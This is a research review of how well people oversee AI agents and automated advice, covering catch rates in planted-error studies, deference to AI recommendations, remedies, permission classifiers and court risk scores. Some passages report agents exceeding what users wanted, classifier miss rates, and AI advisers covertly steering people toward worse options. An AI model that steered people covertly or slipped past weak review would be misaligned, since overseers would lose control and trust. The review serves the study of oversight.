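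Each tester saw only one planted error, so the experiment can't show whether everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven or a careful seventh of people catch nearly all of them. The difference matters to an organisation that can choose its overseers. For the same reason, the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose the moment for the swap, and testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Fatigue can't be the only cause, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

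Anthropic was also justifying a product change. Its announcement doesn't list the commands used in the experiment, and a set that closely resembled the classifier's own rules would make the classifier look more accurate than it is. The published results don't include a false alarm rate either, and a safeguard can reach any catch rate if it blocks enough commands, including harmless ones.

An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports evidence on both doubts. At the time, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 commands from employees' ordinary work, so it wasn't succeeding by blocking everything. But it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic has since strengthened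 the classifier, but the 89% probably still depends on the commands being clearly dangerous. A different set of commands could narrow the gap between 89% and 14%, but seems unlikely to reverse it.

In the post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests wear people down but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He would rather run agents without access to anything they could badly damage. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is consistent with the experiment only if careful review of a few important actions works much better than clicking through dozens of prompts, which the experiment didn't test.

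People can miss errors even when they review carefully. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects without any visible sign of failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Many did check the agent's work, but with general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. Slowing reviewers down would not help much if they don't know what a defect looks like.

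### From the laboratory to the workplace

The percentages from these experiments are poor forecasts of what a professional will catch at work. One reason is that the experimenters chose how often the machine would be wrong:

| Overseers | How often the machine was wrong | Errors they handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the flight simulator | 12% of events | 59% of unannounced events; 35% of wrong instructions |
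| Radiologists with made-up suggestions | 30% of images after the first ten | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| British screening readers | 47% of images | 39% of missed cancers; 39% of false alarms |
| Claude Code testers | One planted prompt per session | 14% |

A deployed system may be wrong in only one case in 200, or even less often. Since people miss more targets when targets are rare, an expert who catches 40% of errors in a study with many errors could catch a smaller share at work. Anthropic's experiment has the most realistic error rate and the lowest catch rate, though its testers also differed from those in the other experiments in almost every other way.

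People also catch fewer errors in laboratory experiments because participants are often new to the system and face no consequences for mistakes. Professionals can learn a system's habits over months, and for some, detection is the main part of the job. The airport screeners who found 88% of the weapons inserted into their X-ray images were doing their regular jobs, using software that regularly showed them what they had missed. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning show that professional training isn't enough by itself.

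Comparisons between conditions in an experiment are a better guide for organisations than its exact percentages. Students missed far more of the same events when a computer aid failed to announce them, and experienced screening readers missed more of the same cancers when AI failed to mark them. An organisation that adds an automated warning system should therefore expect its staff to catch fewer of the problems the system misses. To find out how many fewer, it will have to plant errors among its own cases and measure how many its staff catch with and without the system.

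*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a researcher supervising AI agents in real scientific work. In three experiments, the human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors introduced by the subordinate agents. These figures aren't directly comparable to the Claude Code testers' 14%, because other agents caught many of the errors, possibly before the human had a chance to, and the count excludes errors that nobody noticed. The human and the agents also tended to find different errors. The agents often traced faults through code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense.

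## Experiments on deferring to AI advice and on ignoring it

An experimenter can plant an error only where some answer is clearly wrong. If a birthday present arrives a day late, a clerk could reasonably refund half the price or all of it, so neither choice is an error. It still matters whether the clerk or the AI agent made the choice, because the shop asks for the clerk's approval to get a second opinion.

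### Choices set by a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that when experts use AI agents, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, but the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, using a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts who had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had.

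Each analyst spent about an hour working with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had raised farms' productivity, then recommend extending the service to every farm or ending it. Along the way they faced four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
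- compare farms' productivity after adjusting for other differences, or compare how much it changed over time;
- cover all member farms or only those enrolled in the service;
- count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more.

Both options were defensible each time. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

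On the four analytical choices, analysts matched the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had ignored it. They chose a given option in roughly 86% of cases when the agent favoured it and 14% when it favoured the alternative, a gap of 72 percentage points. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. That was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed.

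The analysts later remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The omission may not have been deliberate, because someone who accepts a good argument can give it as their reason without thinking to say where it came from. Either way, an organisation can't learn from written justifications how much its experts deferred.

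The agent's preference had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. It moved the analysts by 17 points (*p* = 0.069), and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. The indirect effect may have been larger. The agent's preferences on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, so it needs repeating on new data. If the result holds, a manager who reviews only the final recommendation sees it after earlier choices have largely settled it.

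Registering an analysis plan should stop researchers from choosing an analysis to suit the results, but these researchers registered theirs only after 17 of the 50 analysts had started. The 72-point gap is too large for such a choice to explain, but the 17-point estimate deserves more caution.

The trial used one task with made-up data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. It didn't include a human colleague arguing as confidently as the AI, so it can't show whether people defer more to an AI than to a person. The instruction to take sides was artificial, although agents have preferences without one. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned preference chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten teams using that agent could reach the same conclusion and mistake it for ten independent findings.

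Using the agent probably also prevented some mistakes. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The experts weren't randomly assigned to work with or without the agent, so differences between the groups could account for some of this, but probably not for the whole gap in flaws. An employer might therefore get more competent analyses even though its experts had barely considered the main choices in them.

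### Avoiding an algorithm, or preferring one

Older experiments found people rejecting advice that would have helped them. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. One task was to predict how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and sometimes get them wrong, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in a model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

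Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answers. They moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people. This preference was weaker when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among those with forecasting experience. National security professionals gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

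Doctors show a similar reluctance. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians, who judged written cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after receiving a diagnostic result. The researchers randomly presented the result as either an AI prediction or a dipstick test, which doctors commonly use. Both were equally accurate, but doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI. About a third largely ignored it. Those doctors worked in clinics that used less technology, but they otherwise treated patients much as their colleagues did.

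More trust in the AI wouldn't have solved every problem. Doctors who used it wrongly treated positive and negative results as equally informative. When they saw the AI's prediction alongside a second result that added nothing new, they counted the same evidence twice. These mistakes led them to prescribe more antibiotics when they had the AI result.

### Relying on AI and still underusing it

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measured how much weight people gave an AI system's assessments. In July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They saw the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned to each statement being true, and they could search the web. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 80% of statements rated 80% likely to be true were true. Participants earned a bonus for each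 correct answer and learned the truth after each statement.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by copying the AI. They did much better than the AI when it was unsure, and were right 62% of the time when it gave a probability of 50%. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy it. They checked less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when it was certain than when it was at 50%, but they still overruled it too often.

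They erred mainly by trusting their own findings too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, whereas correcting their slight neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1.

The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) reports a different problem in an earlier study of professional radiologists by Agarwal and other colleagues. The radiologists often overrode confident AI predictions, and receiving the predictions didn't improve their average performance, although the AI outperformed two-thirds of them.

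A simple formula shows how both groups could reject good advice. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If a statement starts at even odds and the AI's evidence is independent of the person's, then

final odds = (AI's odds)ᵇ × (person's odds)ᶜ.

The exponents *b* and *c* are the weights the person gives to each source, and someone who combines the evidence correctly uses 1 for both. Suppose the AI's assessment is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, while the person's own evidence suggests 20%, or 1 to 4. The weights that Agarwal and colleagues report give these results:

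| Person deciding | Weight on AI | Weight on own evidence | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who combines both correctly | 1 | 1 | 69% |
| Online fact-checker | 0.8 | 1.6 | 39% |
| Radiologist | 0.26 | 0.87 | 35% |

The fact-checker would wrongly overrule the AI out of overconfidence, and the radiologist would do so out of distrust of the AI. Telling the fact-checker to trust the AI more would not address the main problem, which is overconfidence.

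### Whether people and AI do better together

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better on average than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The losses came in decision tasks, while results were significantly better in tasks of creating something, such as text.

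These results are averages over very different tasks, and the experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, before today's models. They still show that adding a reviewer to a system that is more accurate than the reviewer can lower the system's accuracy. An organisation might still want the reviewer if the few errors the reviewer catches are the most harmful ones, since an average score may count trivial and disastrous mistakes equally.

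Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern in the second stage of their experiment, where new participants judged statements under several arrangements:

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's assessment | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people who see its assessment | 74.9% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people who don't see its assessment | 74.7% |

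People improved on the AI only when they left its confident answers alone. On the remaining statements, seeing its assessment made almost no difference. This favours sending the refund shop's clerk only the cases the agent is unsure about, provided the agent's confidence is calibrated. But the clerk would then never see a forged receipt that the agent was confident about.

In August 2026 the researchers updated their paper with estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, using web search. Sol alone classified 86.4% of statements correctly. If people saw Sol's assessments and made the final decisions, responding as they had to GPT-4o's, accuracy would be only 83.0%. The best division of work would reach 86.7%, with people deciding about 14% of statements. The 83.0% and 86.7% figures are predictions, and people may learn to overrule a better model less often. Sol's true accuracy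 is probably higher than 86.4%, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

### Why people follow in one study and resist in another

Some of the conflict arises because the studies used different baselines. Herdağdelen and colleagues compared their analysts with people whom the agent didn't influence at all. Agarwal and colleagues compared theirs with someone who combines the evidence perfectly. Under the first standard, the fact-checkers would count as influenced, and under the second, as too resistant. But different baselines can't explain why Danish doctors responded less to an AI than to an equally accurate dipstick.

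Speaking first gives an agent an advantage. In 77% of decisions in the analysts' trial, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. But it also changed the minds of many analysts who had already taken a side, so it could persuade without speaking first. The fact-checkers saw the AI's assessment before they looked anything up, and still relied too heavily on their own evidence. The Danish doctors judged each case before seeing a result, which may have anchored them, but those who received the dipstick also judged first.

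Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation, that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, fits the analysts' trial in one respect, because both options were defensible and nobody could see the agent pick a wrong one. It fits the fact-checkers less well, because they saw the AI's mistakes throughout the experiment and still gave its advice nearly the right weight. Perhaps people forgive errors more easily when an AI gives probabilities instead of flat answers, since statements rated 70% likely should turn out false three times in ten.

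People's confidence in their own answers explains more. The analysts were new to the subject, and many probably had no opinion when the agent offered one. The fact-checkers had found evidence and trusted it too much. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say “I don't know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) shows what can happen when people know little. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With AI available, participants almost stopped declining and their confidence nearly doubled, but they were right only about a third as often as without it.

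A refund clerk might similarly overrule the agent about a parcel she has traced herself, yet accept whatever goodwill payment it suggests for a late birthday present. Frequent overrides on lost parcels would then be weak evidence of her independence on goodwill payments. General expertise seems to matter less than having a view on the specific case. 凤凰网 reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence on the analysts, though with only 50 analysts, the trial could have missed a moderate difference. Confidence doesn't explain the radiologists' behavior either, since they gave their own evidence slightly too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice. That seems hard to reconcile with the agent's influence on the analysts, who were also professionals.

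Effort matters when checking could settle the question. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants followed the AI less and admitted ignorance more often, though still far less often than people without AI. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who took a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, but finished less as a result. Such checking can expose an invalid solution, but it wouldn't settle which of two defensible measures an analyst should choose. The time the fact-checkers saved had little effect on the quality of their own evidence, so reduced effort explains little of their error.

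The agent in the analysts' trial also argued for its choice and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the alternative. A dipstick result or a bare probability gives people no argument to adopt. Conversation can move people even when one option is better. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about personal and financial decisions. Advisers with hidden instructions to promote a worse option raised the odds that people preferred it roughly five- to eightfold, and most participants still called them helpful.

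However, advice can influence people without including an argument, since bare numerical estimates also shifted the pathologists' answers. Agarwal and colleagues cite other studies in which adding explanations to an AI's classifications had little overall effect on people's accuracy. The experiments that found strong deference also differed from the others in their tasks, participants and incentives. To isolate the effect of argument, researchers would need to give people the same AI's advice on the same cases, randomly presenting it as either a probability or an argued recommendation.

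## Experiments on making oversight work better

A manager can reduce the number of wrong refunds a clerk approves by telling her to be stricter, but she will then also refuse more honest customers. To show that a remedy does better than this, a trial has to record what people do both when the machine is right and when it is wrong.

### Warnings and training

A warning on the screen costs almost nothing. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with 616 people in all. Participants imagined they were doctors and sorted fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. Most of them classified 60 samples with suggestions from a simulated AI system, then 25 more without it. The system was always wrong about one kind of sample, which made up ten of the 60. People misclassified that kind of sample this often:

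| Experiment | What people read beforehand | Errors with the AI on | Errors once it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| First | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| First | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Second | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
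| Third | The same warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, people who read about the AI's errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and did about as well as others on the remaining samples. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to stress a system's errors than its accuracy. They may be right, but in the first experiment the group told "20% wrong" did not differ significantly from the group told "80% correct".

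The third experiment repeated the second, but this time the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Wrong advice raised the error rate from 4% to 35%, and the warning lowered it by only 3 points. After the AI was turned off, unwarned people did worse than people who had never used it, while warned people did not differ significantly from them. This is weak evidence that the warning helped, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

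Not knowing that the AI made errors can't explain much of this. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who used the AI said they had noticed mistakes, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They could work out most of what was in the warning for themselves.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites studies of medical diagnosis in which prompts at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching clinicians about bias beforehand, though longer training might do more.

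### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Psychologists call such prompts cognitive forcing functions. They include checklists, enforced pauses and requests to rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues applied three of them to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online workers. Each worker saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and explained them.

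One group chose first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. Another saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and a third had to wait 30 seconds for it. Together, these groups relied significantly less on wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and its explanation straight away. They still followed some wrong suggestions in cases they would have judged better alone. Because the result combines all three designs, it does not isolate the effect of deciding first.

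The designs that reduced reliance the most got the worst ratings from the people using them. They also gave the most help to people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. An organisation will probably lose the benefit if it lets staff choose their own interface, but even if it imposes the design, the people who need it most may benefit least.

Later results are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review, lists cognitive forcing among the interventions that had a positive influence in experiments. But *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. People can also be swayed after forming their own opinion, as the analysts often switched sides when the agent disagreed.

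For the refund shop, the main drawback is extra labour, because a clerk who settles every case before seeing the agent's answer does all her old work and more. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much friction can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

The shop could instead hide the agent's answer on one request in twenty, chosen at random. That would keep the clerk in practice and again give the shop a set of decisions she made independently of the agent, which it lost under supervised use. It would protect the other nineteen requests only if the habit of checking carried over to them, which the shop would have to measure.

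### Explanations

People seldom study each explanation an AI gives, so showing a clerk why the agent proposes a refund may not help her spot a bad reason. Buçinca and colleagues describe evidence that people take the mere presence of explanations as a sign of competence, which can make them trust wrong advice more. Vicente and Matute point out that the review by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI perform together.

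Explanations can work in some cases even if their average effect is zero. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants, that looked for such cases. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. The clerk can check "The courier's record shows no signature" in seconds if the record is displayed beside it. "This customer's claims follow a low-risk pattern" sounds just as informative, but she would have to go through the whole account to check it.

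Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied why explanations can have opposite effects on people. They asked 200 people to classify prices with the help of an AI system and randomly assigned each person to one condition. In half of the conditions, participants saw an explanation of which features lay behind each recommendation. The researchers counted how often participants abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice.

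Seeing the system as more transparent went directly with fewer such mistakes. But it also went with greater trust in the system's competence and a tendency to hold the system responsible for the result, and both of those went with more mistakes. The effects pull against each other:

total effect = better checking (fewer mistakes) + more trust and less responsibility (more mistakes).

Two shops could therefore add the same kind of explanation and get opposite results. Explanations had no comparable effects when the AI was right, so they did not offset the harm by helping people accept good advice. The researchers assigned only the explanations at random, so the mechanism is less certain than the experiment's random design suggests. Participants rated their own trust and responsibility, and people who trust AI may also differ in other ways.

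For the shop, it seems sensible to show the clerk the evidence she needs and leave out general assurances about the agent's reasoning. The screen should also make clear that the decision is hers.

### Making the job bearable

A clerk who knows how to check a proposal may still stop making the effort after two months. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week and comment on its behaviour.

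After six weeks the tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. In week nine the researchers changed the interface to let tutors choose which conversations to review, save some for later, discuss them with one another, message students and receive feedback on their own comments. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions to reflect what the tutors had said.

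Tutors liked choosing their own conversations and sharing them with colleagues. Seven of the eight rated their sense of mastery higher than before, and the eighth tutor's rating stayed the same. But they still found the job repetitive and doubted that their reviews mattered. Tutors also rated the workload as somewhat less tolerable than before, possibly because the end of term was approaching.

Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can make up for a system that doesn't act on what overseers report. The tutors' complaints fit that argument well. The study doesn't show whether happier tutors also catch more errors, because it had no comparison group and did not measure a catch rate. Measuring one would have been hard, since the tutors lacked a shared standard for how the assistant should behave. A shop will have the same trouble measuring how many wrong refunds its reviewers catch if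 it hasn't decided what counts as a wrong refund.

Overseers who choose their own cases may neglect the dull ones. A clerk might leave a boring but costly kind of fraud unexamined, so the shop should still assign her some cases at random.

### Planted errors as practice

Planted errors measure the catch rate, and they can also give overseers the feedback that the tutors lacked. A clerk who approves a forged receipt usually never finds out. If the shop planted the receipt, it can show her within seconds what she overlooked.

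Airports have more experience with planting test cases than anyone, but all the screeners at the European airport worked with the software on, so their 88% detection rate doesn't show how much planting helped. Planted weapons also make threats more common, so detection could improve just because screeners become readier to flag a bag. Similarly, if a shop's clerks start rejecting more valid refunds in the month that seeding begins, they have become more suspicious but no better at telling valid requests from invalid ones.

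Feedback doesn't correct every bias, since the online fact-checkers stayed overconfident even though they received feedback after each of 30 statements. Thirty answers may be too few to learn from, or people may need to be told what kind of mistake they keep making.

To test whether feedback helps clerks catch errors, the shop could plant the same errors for all of them but give feedback to only half, chosen at random. After a month, it would test everyone on kinds of error that it had not planted. If it reused the same kinds, the test might show only that clerks had learned to recognise the manager's planted errors.

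### Fewer decisions and shorter shifts

People might also check more carefully if they had less to check. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to run a single command. Users can more easily form an opinion about a plan, and they haven't yet committed to it.

The gap is large, but these rates measure how often users reject something, not how many of the harmful actions they catch. Users may reject plans because they would prefer a different approach, while nearly all the single commands may deserve approval. A good plan can also contain a harmful step that only shows up later. Approving plans still seems a better use of a person's attention than approving every command, but something else then has to check the individual steps.

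Another way to reduce the load is to give people only the cases the AI is unsure about. That raised accuracy in the fact-checking experiment, but mostly by keeping people away from answers the AI had right, so the result doesn't show that they paid closer attention to the rest.

Rotating overseers in short turns might reduce fatigue for a clerk who watches a live list, since a half-hour break helped Mackworth's watchers. But each overseer would have to catch up on what is going on when her turn starts. If a clerk needs as long as Bainbridge's plant operators to get a feel for the process, she would spend at least half of a half-hour turn catching up. Overlapping shifts would reduce this problem but would mean paying two people for part of the time.

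### Automated reviewers

The alternative to making human reviewers more attentive is to have a second machine do the reviewing. Claude Code's auto mode hands most approvals to a classifier, which did far better than the paid testers. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026.

Results from other tests vary widely. Anthropic tested the classifier on its employees' work and on invented attempts to leak data. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used requests that deliberately left unclear how much the agent was allowed to do.

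| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 10,000 ordinary actions | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of the agent going too far | 17% | – |
| Anthropic: 1,000 invented data leaks | 5.7% | – |
| Apollo Research: synthetic attacks | 12%, then 7% | – |
| Ji and colleagues: 253 actions on ambiguous requests | 81% | 20% |

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also reflects Anthropic's choice to use two stages in the classifier. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first flagged. The first stage alone would miss only 6.6% of the real cases, but it would block 8.5% of ordinary actions.

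Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful. The first stage alone would stop about 9 and needlessly block about 850 others. Both stages together would stop about 8 and needlessly block about 40. Letting through one more harmful action to avoid about 800 interruptions is reasonable for everyday programming, but perhaps not for work on a hospital's live database.

On the ambiguous requests, the classifier blocked 19% of unsafe actions and 20% of safe ones, so a block didn't indicate that an action was unsafe. Ji and colleagues stress that their figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed the requests to probe the limits of what the user had permitted. They also ran the test before Anthropic's later improvements. Even so, adding the classifier raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%. An automated reviewer can be very good at recognising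 obvious danger but of little use when it's hard to work out what the user meant.

Evidence from real use looks better for the classifier. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also exclude unflagged sessions.

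Another reviewer in development bases its decisions on what a command actually does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, then has a language model judge the effects and undoes them if it objects. They compared it with six existing systems on 682 programming tasks:

| Arrangement | Tasks ending in harm | Tasks completed safely |
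|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% |
| Six existing systems | 14.8% to 21.2% | 44.0% to 54.1% |
| Reviewer that sees the effects | 6.7% | 48.6% |

The new reviewer cut harm by two-thirds, but fewer tasks got finished. Claude Code's auto mode had the lowest rate of harm among the existing systems, although Wu and colleagues ran it with another company's model as the classifier, so the figure doesn't measure Anthropic's own product. The new method also works only where a trial run is possible. The shop can test a change to its customer database on a copy, but it can't take back money that has reached a customer's bank.

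Automated reviewers can also show something like automation bias. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models pieces of code to check for security flaws, along with notes from a tool that analyses code without running it, and falsified some of the notes. When a note wrongly listed a safety check as present, the models' detection rate for real flaws was up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes about the same operations. When a note wrongly listed a check as missing, accuracy never fell significantly, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

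Telling models to treat the notes with caution didn't reliably help, just as warning people didn't. Having the model verify each note in a separate step worked better, raising one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained less, and its gain could have been chance. If the shop adds an automated reviewer, that reviewer should therefore open the courier's record itself rather than accept the agent's word that it is in order.

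### How the remedies compare

Few of these trials lasted more than one session. Vicente and Matute's second and third experiments took about 14 minutes, and Faas and colleagues observe that most empirical work on oversight consists of short laboratory studies. Their own study ran for three months but didn't count missed errors.

| Remedy | Best evidence of an effect | Main cost | Strength of the evidence |
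|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 13 points fewer errors in one experiment, 3 in its repeat | Almost none | Randomised but inconsistent; minutes long |
| Deciding first | Less reliance on wrong advice, for three designs together | Extra work; people dislike it | Randomised; failed in psychiatric decisions |
| Explanations | Help when checking is easier than doing the task | Can raise trust and shift responsibility | Randomised; results conflict |
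| Better-designed work | Seven of eight tutors felt more capable | Development time | Three months, but no comparison group or catch rate |
| Planted errors with feedback | 88% detection at one airport | Staff time to make realistic errors | Real work, but nobody without feedback to compare |
| Fewer, larger decisions | 39% of plans rejected, against 3% of commands | Single steps need another check | Usage records; no catch rate |
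| Rotation | Breaks restored attention on radar-style watches | More staff and handovers | Old laboratory work on a different task |
| Automated reviewer | Misses from 6% to 81%, depending on the test | Needless blocks, from 0.4% to 20% | Many cases, but no long randomised trial |

The trials were short, which matters most for remedies that work by interrupting a habit. A question that makes clerks stop and think at first can become one they click through without thinking by the end of the month. Automated reviewers don't tire, but the agent they review and the work people give it both change, so short trials may not predict their performance either. The shop should try any of these remedies on some of its clerks first, then compare catch rates and wrongly rejected refunds after several weeks, when the novelty has worn off.

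## Field studies in courts, hospitals and public agencies

In field studies, judges, social workers and doctors use automated advice for years, on cases where a mistake can hurt someone. Researchers don't plant errors in those cases, so they have to find indirect ways to tell which advice was wrong.

### Risk scores in American courts

Many American courts give judges a risk score, a statistical prediction of whether a defendant will be arrested again or miss a court date. The score usually comes with a recommendation, which the judge is free to reject. In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, with a recommendation to keep those with low scores out of jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores changed judges' sentences but did not detectably improve public safety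 or reduce incarceration.

In a 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders whose scores were just above or below the cutoff. These offenders were nearly alike except for the recommendation. Those who just qualified for leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet fewer than half of all offenders recommended for an alternative to jail got one, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

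The judges' departures from the scores consistently favored young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Full compliance with the scores would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the actual rise was 4 points. Anyone who evaluated these decisions only by reoffending would count the leniency as a mistake, though the judges may have fully understood the risk.

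### Whether the judges were right to disagree

If an algorithm recommends release and the judge refuses, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this problem using 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city where cases were assigned to judges almost at random. Since the judges saw similar mixes of defendants, the records of judges who released nearly everyone helped to show how the people jailed by stricter judges would have behaved.

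They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, which separates skill from leniency. If a judge ranks defendants as the algorithm does but prefers to release more of them, the misconduct rate among those released will be the same as if the algorithm were set to release that many.

Overriding the algorithm raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges made overrides that were no better than random. Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a court administrator could not have identified the good ones by counting overrides. The administrator also could not have given the work only to the best 10%, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably.

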